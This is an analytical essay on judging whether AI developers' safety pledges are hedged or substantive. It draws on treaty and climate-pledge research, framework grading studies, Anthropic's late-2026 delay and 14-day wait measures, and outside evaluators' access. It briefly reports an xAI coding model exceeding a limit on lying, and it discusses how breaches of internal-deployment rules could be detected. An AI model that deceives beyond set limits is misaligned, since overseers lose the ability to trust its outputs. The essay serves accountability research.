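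The study's worst problem is its measure of vagueness for each country, which multiplies an agreement's vagueness score by 1 if the country ratified it and by 0 if it didn't. The measure therefore partly records which agreements a country joined. This undermines the finding that vagueness makes countries less likely to ratify, because ratification is part of both the supposed cause and the outcome. The link with emissions has a similar weakness, because countries that join agreements differ in many other ways from those that stay out.

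The theory is more useful for predicting whether exact wording drives signatories away. Earlier research on 211 environmental treaties, reviewed by Kassab and Zaki, found that precise obligations reduced membership, while clear rules on monitoring and enforcement did not. The version of the theory that Kassab and Zaki (2025) published in *Energy Economics* predicts that precision deters countries mainly when their capacities are very uneven or many of them have little. If most are reasonably capable, precision can attract members, because each gains more from joining when the text commits the others to something definite. If that carries over to AI, a few leading developers could agree on exact terms more easily than a group that also included much weaker firms.

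### Climate promises by companies

Company climate pledges resemble AI pledges more closely than treaties do, since a company usually writes its own pledge and can revise it. The evidence is weaker, though, because the wording of these pledges did not vary randomly or by accident.

Bingler, Kraus and colleagues (2024), in *How cheap talk in climate disclosures relates to climate initiatives*, used a language model to find climate commitments in 14,584 annual reports that large companies published between 2010 and 2020. The model classified commitments as specific if they had numbers that someone could check, and as non-specific otherwise. As they explained for PRI, a network of investors, a company's "cheap talk" score is the share of its commitments that are non-specific.

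Companies with more cheap talk tended to have higher emissions and a greater risk to their reputations. Companies that investors had pressed directly through organised campaigns had less cheap talk. Voluntary disclosure schemes, which ask companies to report under a common set of headings, didn't reliably reduce it.

This is consistent with the idea that companies are vague where they don't intend to do much, but there are other possible explanations. A cement maker may pollute heavily and also be unsure which technologies it will have, so its industry could explain both its emissions and its vague wording. The score also doesn't distinguish vague promises from general ones. For example, "We will stop burning coal at all our sites" contains no number, but it is general and fairly precise.

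Emissions are also an imperfect measure of conduct. *Measuring climate credibility?* (2026) points out that a company can lower its reported emissions by selling a dirty division, without anyone polluting less. A growing company can emit more in total while emitting less per unit of output. The paper also cautions against treating climate talk as a costly signal, since a company gives up almost nothing by mentioning the climate on a call with investors.

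Companies can also be specific without promising anything. In *Discourse vs emissions* (2025), 86.5 percent of the companies studied stated climate commitments. Of those, 83.1 percent also gave specific details that others could verify, but so did 42.9 percent of the companies without a commitment. About one company in seven stated a commitment but gave no such details. An AI developer can likewise publish exact test results about a model without ruling anything out.

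### Firm, broad and sharp

The human rights study and the satellite experiment varied different properties of wording, so their findings may not conflict, even though precise wording looks better in the first and worse in the second. A pledge is firm if it requires something instead of permitting it, broad if its object term is general, and sharp if that term isn't vague. A drafter can change any of these properties without changing the others.

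Suppose a company wants an AI that can design new viruses, and finds that a team of small models can do together what none of them can do alone. Four invented pledges would treat the team differently:

| Pledge | Firm? | Broad? | Sharp? | Does it rule out the team? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "We will not build any AI system that can design a new virus" | Yes | Yes | Fairly | Yes |
| "We may decline to build any AI system that can design a new virus" | No | Yes | Fairly | No, the company keeps the choice |
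| "We will not train a model that scores above 60 on this virus test" | Yes | No | Yes | No, if each model scores below 60 |
| "We will not build excessively capable biology systems" | Yes | Yes | No | People can argue either way |

Linos and Pegram's evidence suggests that "will not" works better than "may decline", at least when an outsider is checking compliance. Canfil's evidence suggests that "any AI system" works better than a named test once the technology has changed, although the named test would work better for the kind of model its drafters had in mind. Tørstad and Wiborg's finding that vaguer climate pledges were slightly less ambitious is about how much was promised, not whether the pledges were kept.

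None of these studies cleanly compares a general term, such as "can design a new virus", with a vague one, such as "excessively capable". That comparison matters most for promises about "AGI" or "dangerous" systems, where the verb is often firm and the class is certainly broad but has no clear boundary. Canfil's design could test the difference by giving one group of advisers a general treaty and another a vague one. The test would have to measure how much advisers disagree as well as their average answer. If half were certain that a system was forbidden and half were certain that it was allowed, the average would be zero, the same as if everyone were unsure. A promiser who wanted to build the system would much prefer the split, because half the advisers would already agree that it was allowed.

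## How to tell a hedged pledge from a substantive one

Readers of a company's pledge have only its text and the company's later actions to judge it by, so they can't find out how the company would have behaved under different wording. One research team has graded AI companies on what they wrote, and another has graded them on public evidence that they kept their word.

### Grades for words and grades for evidence

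Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, graded twelve safety frameworks that companies published after the Seoul summit. They used 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company finds risks, how it decides how much risk is too much, how it reduces risks, and who has authority over these decisions. For each framework on each criterion, they published a score, quotations, their reasoning and a suggested improvement, so readers can find exactly where they disagree.

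Scores ran from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would score 51 percent. The scores are low partly because the criteria draw on aviation, which has had decades to write its rules.

The detailed scores are better evidence of hedging than the totals. All twelve companies scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk they would accept, often because they used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" when describing steps as large as pausing development.

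Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a documented commitment may not match a company's practice, and that they scored whether commitments were present, not how good they were. Their criteria also reward careful management in general, so a company could earn many marks for having risk officers and audits even if its thresholds permit everything it plans to build. A one-line promise never to train a model above a certain size would earn very few marks, though it might forbid a great deal. Each score also applies to only one version of a text. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the framework that had earned 34 percent.

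In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, the other team, Wang, Huang and colleagues, studied eight commitments that sixteen companies made to the Biden administration in 2023 and 2024. The commitments didn't specify what would count as keeping them, so the team divided them into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each taken word for word from the text. A company scored 1 on an indicator if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator described, and 0 otherwise. The team ignored leaks and press reports, so each company's score depended on what it chose to publish.

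The sixteen companies averaged 54 percent, with OpenAI highest at 83 and Apple lowest at 13. They did worst on protecting model weights, the learned numbers that a thief could copy to run the model. Their average on this commitment was 17 percent, or about eight of the 48 marks available across its three indicators, and eleven companies earned none.

A zero here means that the search found no public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. The companies had promised to protect their weights, not to publish how they did so, and publishing too much could help a thief. Some of them hardly develop models at all. A 1 can also be easy to earn, since one indicator covers only whether the company advances AI safety research.

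Neither study could show whether a promise had changed anything. A company that had always secured its model weights would get full marks for promising to secure them, even though the promise required no change. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report publicly, perhaps six months after making a commitment, what they did differently because of it. Few companies do this, so observers have to estimate a promise's effect in some other way.

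### Six questions

The questions below combine points from the cases and studies in the earlier sections. Nobody has tested how well they predict what a developer or state will do after making a pledge.

1. Can you name a feasible system that the pledge forbids?
2. What changes if you remove each qualifier?
3. Who judges whether the promiser has kept it?
4. Could an outsider see a breach?
5. What has keeping it cost so far?
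6. How easily can the promiser change it?

A useful answer to the opening question describes a system specifically enough for an engineer to start work, such as "a drone that picks its own targets and has no abort button" rather than "a dangerous weapon". The promiser must also be able to build the system while the pledge lasts and have some reason to want it. If informed readers name such a system but disagree about whether the pledge covers it, the object term is vague about a case that matters.

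One way to test a qualifier is to remove it and see which systems the pledge would then forbid. If OpenAI's Pentagon contract didn't limit its weapons clause to cases where the rules require human control, the clause would be an unconditional ban. Some qualifiers are necessary, though, such as "sole object" in the 1899 declaration on gas shells, which kept ordinary explosive shells legal. The next step is to check whether a narrower qualifier would serve the same purpose. An exception for fumes from the explosive itself would have protected ordinary shells without allowing a gas shell that also carried shrapnel.

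Being able to see a breach is different from having the authority to judge it. Anyone could see that xAI's coding model had exceeded the company's limit on lying, but xAI decided that the limit didn't apply. OpenAI and Microsoft's panel on AGI was independent, but it couldn't judge anything until OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI.

Past sacrifices are the best evidence that a pledge has restrained whoever made it. A new pledge has had no time to require any, and that shouldn't count against it. The promiser may also exaggerate the sacrifice, or blame the pledge for a delay that had other causes.

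How easily a pledge can be changed depends on whether the change requires advance notice or another party's consent, and on whether anyone would spot it. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal, which gave the other side time to respond, whereas most company policies require no notice.

These answers shouldn't be added up into a score. A pledge that forbids only what nobody wants to build restrains no one, even if it has an independent judge and a ten-year term. A pledge that forbids a great deal does restrain the company until it is dropped, even if the company can drop it at any time.

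### Anthropic's announcements of November 2026

On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei announced several measures at Anthropic, three of which restrict what the company does with its models. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, for its next model. It would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into better models. It had also halted general release of new frontier models until it improved the classifiers that block misuse.

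The verbs differ, and the press sometimes confused them. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) treats the release halt and the training delay as one measure, which would mean the halt lasts about six weeks, but Amodei gave no end date for the halt.

| | Pretraining delay | 14-day wait | Release halt |
|---|---|---|---|
| What stops | Pretraining of the next model | Use of a new frontier model in capabilities research | General release of new frontier models |
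| What continues | Other research | Research with older models, and safety work with the new one | Training, internal use and perhaps release to selected customers |
| When it ends | January, or later | 14 days after training, for each model | When Anthropic judges its classifiers good enough |
| What an outsider can see | Very little | Very little | Whether a new model is on general sale |

The pretraining delay does well on the opening question because it identifies the forbidden system, which is the model that Anthropic would otherwise have started training in November. The qualifier "at least" for once restricts the company, which can lengthen the delay but not shorten it. Amodei wrote that Anthropic could extend it "if we are not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January", though Anthropic itself judges that progress.

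It is harder to detect a breach. A reader of StanislavKrym's post about the delay asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and be spending the time on later training stages, as it would have done anyway. Another reader replied that an insider would expose such a public lie. Both points are reasonable, and outsiders can't settle the question.

The evidence on how much Anthropic gave up by delaying its model is mixed. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that Anthropic's shares, which had begun trading that month, rose about 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. The rise suggests that investors didn't expect the delay to do much harm, but they may also have been relieved that no incident had caused it, since rumours had spread over the weekend that Anthropic had found ways to defeat encryption. Anthropic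 more clearly gave something up by transferring staff. It had already moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security work indefinitely, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and was moving more than 100 others.

The 14-day wait looks like the most exact of the three, though its length is more precise than the condition that triggers it. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes the rule, which applies for 14 days "after training each model that advances the frontier of capabilities".

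It is unclear whose frontier is meant. If it is the world's, the pledge doesn't cover a new Claude that only catches up with a rival's best model. The White House commitments had the same problem. The July 2023 version covered models more powerful than the industry's frontier, and the September version covered models more powerful than the company's own best. The later wording is better for this purpose because it can apply to every developer, including those behind the industry's frontier.

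When the 14 days start also matters. Suppose training ends on 15 March, and Anthropic has a saved copy from 1 March that is nearly as good. Read literally, the quoted sentence lets researchers use the earlier copy straight away, because the 14 days begin only after training. This would defeat the rule's purpose, and there is no sign that Anthropic intends it.

*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), published nineteen days before Amodei's essay, deals with both points. It would apply the wait to every saved copy of a model once any copy is substantially more capable than the last model to complete its wait. The developer would send an auditor a *hash* of each copy, a short string computed from the weights that changes if even one weight changes. After the wait, the auditor can compute the hash of the model in use and confirm that the developer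 filed the same hash at least 14 days earlier. The hash can't show whether anyone used the model in the meantime, so checking that requires usage logs or someone on site.

Anthropic is adopting the wait "as an experiment" rather than as a standing rule, so the company can stop without breaking its word. Amodei describes the measures as first steps that Anthropic hopes "to formalize over time", so they aren't formal yet.

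The release halt has the vaguest end condition, because Anthropic didn't publish the standard that its classifiers have to reach. It is also the easiest to monitor, because everyone will know the halt is over the day a new frontier model goes on general sale, even if they can't tell whether the classifiers have improved.

### How much time the measures buy

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects with a model from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development. In the model, the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to study the waiting periods, including the longer one that Amodei wants the law to require.

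| Measure | What it postpones | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining delay of six weeks | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
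| | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

So a 42-day delay sets progress back by about 6 percent of that time, or roughly two and a half days. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the delay, so the run that starts in January can use what they have learned since November. The resulting model should be somewhat better than one trained earlier, which presumably recovers most of the lost time.

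A 14-day wait can delay progress by more than 14 days because it recurs. Each model helps to build the next, so every generation arrives a little later than it would have. Häggström, who found the promise almost indescribably small, supposes that six more generations of Claude would follow once AI began to improve itself rapidly. Six waits of 14 days come to 84 days, but Gould and Bostock calculate a delay of 37. They explain that research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

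All these figures come from one family of models of a process nobody has observed, and Lifland says the ranges for the longer waits are wide. The estimates for the 14-day wait also assume that Anthropic keeps it up throughout the period in which AI speeds up its own development, which is a strong assumption because the wait is an experiment.

On these estimates, the pretraining delay does very little to slow the race, although Amodei announced it under the heading "Pacing the Frontier" and called six weeks "very substantial" in a race this close. He could fairly object that its stated aim is to improve the security of the weights and the alignment of the model. Six weeks of work on those might be very valuable even if dangerous capabilities arrive on almost the same day, and the AI Futures estimate doesn't measure that benefit.

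Lifland still sees some value in the 14-day wait as practice. A company that has never kept a new model away from its own researchers will discover which teams need exceptions and whether it can enforce the rule. It would be better to learn this from a two-week wait than from a three-month one that a law had just imposed.

### Five earlier pledges

The same questions distinguish pledges that sound much alike. The table applies them to China's proposed ban on weapons with five traits, Google's deleted promise about weapons, Anthropic's refusal to let Claude run fully autonomous weapons, and two OpenAI promises, one to stop competing with a careful rival close to AGI and one to halt development at its "Critical" threshold.

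| | China, 2022 | Google, 2018 | Anthropic, 2026 | OpenAI's Charter, 2018 | OpenAI's halt, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feasible system it forbids | One that armies hardly want | Software that aims weapons | Claude attacking with nobody able to step in | OpenAI's own next model, if a rival qualifies | A Critical model with no adequate safeguards specified |
| Effect of removing a qualifier | Without "all of the five", many real weapons could be covered | Without "principal", general-purpose models could be covered | Without "entirely", supervised weapons might be covered | Without "value-aligned, safety-conscious", any close rival would qualify | Without the condition about safeguards, the halt would never end |
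| Who judges | Nobody yet, since it is a proposal | Google | Anthropic, or a court if the contract is in dispute | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Could an outsider see a breach? | Seldom | Sometimes, through contracts and staff | Rarely, and nor could Anthropic | They could see OpenAI competing, but not whether it had to stop | Not without access to training records |
| Cost so far | None known | Partly why it didn't bid for a $10 billion contract | Federal business and a long legal fight | None known | Some delayed training |
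| How it can change | China can restate its position | Google deleted it in 2025 | Anthropic can offer new terms | OpenAI can edit it | OpenAI can rewrite it |

Anthropic's limit has the best evidence of restraint, although it would rank near the bottom if judged only on verification. Google's promise also seems to have restrained the company for almost seven years, and then ended because nothing made it hard to delete.

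The Charter's wording is the most demanding of the five, but no one can point to anything OpenAI has given up because of it. That may be because no rival has qualified, so the record can't show what OpenAI would do if one did.

OpenAI's halt is the hardest to classify. The company did stop some training in August 2026, but the break-in at Hugging Face might have led it to do that anyway. The halt looks partly substantive. To say more, an observer would need the training records and evidence of what the company's leaders were considering at the time.

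China's proposal is the clearest case of a hedged pledge, and a strict inspector would change nothing about that.

### Letting outsiders in

For promises about training or internal use, whether outsiders can detect a breach depends mostly on whether the company gives them access. In September 2026 Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so they could check whether it followed its safety practices and commitments. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from the nonprofit METR had started work. SecureBio and Accenture were also working with the company as evaluators.

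EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees have desks, company equipment and access to internal tools at Anthropic. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, notes that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, though it can require them to remove certain sensitive findings.

A METR study published on 5 November shows how such an arrangement can work. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, describes a small team's 11-week study of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. The team reviewed data on released and unreleased models, computing, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 people. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at roughly twice its earlier pace, though the figure could be from 1.1 to 2.9 times,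 depending on how the team analysed the tests.

A factor of two matters because it is one of the thresholds in Anthropic's scaling policy. In August the company told the public that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the company was less sure in the private version of the same report. Its central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

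In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of mid-July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. No outsider could have said this with authority without access to the private report. Anthropic still decided whether its threshold had been crossed, but it was no longer the only one with the information to assess this.

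Readers still had to take much of the reasoning on trust. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic gave the plausible reason that the information could help other developers move faster. METR was free to report the redactions and say whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. The right to report redactions is valuable because readers who know what is missing can discount a conclusion accordingly.

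In September, before the access began, Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it was not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties would have to withdraw from an audit. Gyges also objects that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has.

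METR's finding about the threshold is some evidence against the worry about independence, since a captured evaluator would have had an easy reason to accept "less than two". The objection about authority is stronger, because METR can report that Anthropic has crossed a line but can't stop it, and METR needs Anthropic's continued consent to keep its role. But Anthropic would have to end the arrangement publicly, and observers would learn something from that too.

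Staff numbers may matter less than Gyges suggests, at least for a rule such as the 14-day wait. Suppose Anthropic kept complete logs of how its employees used a new model, and 1 percent of the sessions broke the rule. Evaluators who checked 200 random sessions would have about an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰) of finding at least one breach. A few people could check that many in a week. But the calculation holds only if the logs are complete, and random checks would do little to catch a small team that used the model without recording it.

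Evaluators with access inside a company also can't check what happens outside it. At Anthropic's offices, they could check a promise about training or internal research, but not the company's weapons limit, because Anthropic itself can't see how the military uses Claude.

OpenAI made its own access agreements with outside assessors in November 2026. The detailed terms of such agreements matter a great deal to observers. An evaluator that can report what it wasn't allowed to see, and that the developer can't force to wait until after a launch to publish, is a much more reliable source than one that merely works on site.

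### Honest doubt and exact numbers

Loose wording in a pledge is by itself only weak evidence of evasion, because honest developers use it too. As an invented example, suppose half of all developers are honestly unsure what to forbid and half want to keep their options open. The unsure ones write a vague term 80 percent of the time and the evasive ones 90 percent. Seeing a vague term then raises the chance that a developer is evasive from 50 percent to 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8), or about 53 percent.

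Now suppose a university offers the developer a workable definition, and the developer rejects it without giving a reason. If an unsure developer would do this 10 percent of the time and an evasive one 60 percent, the chance that this developer is evasive rises to 87 percent. The percentages are made up, but honest and evasive promisers probably differ more in how they respond to a better definition than in how they word the original pledge.

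It is also informative to see which way a company resolves its doubtful calls. Anthropic and METR researchers were both quite uncertain how to read the evidence on research speed, so it would be unfair to treat the lack of a firm answer as a trick. It is fairer to criticise the public version of the August report, which gave a definite "not yet" where the private version had expressed real doubt. One such choice proves little, but if a company regularly leaves its doubts out of its public statements, and the omission always lets it carry on, honest uncertainty becomes a poor explanation.

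The opposite mistake is to treat an exact number as a sign of restraint. "14 days" and "six weeks" sound stricter than "we would strongly consider pausing", and a grader who rewards precision will mark them higher. To judge how much a number restricts a company, an observer has to know what the company would have done without it. A required wait of 14 days would add only four days if Anthropic already spent ten days testing each new model before its researchers could use it, but the full two weeks if it normally gave them the model on the first day.

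An exact number, even one that is too small, also makes it easy to see when a company weakens its pledge. If Anthropic ever cuts the wait from 14 days to ten, everyone who reads the new rule will notice. Stelling and colleagues make the same point about explicit limits on risk, and found that some companies had weakened their frameworks over time without clear justification. A company that has promised only "appropriate" caution can become less cautious without revising its pledge.
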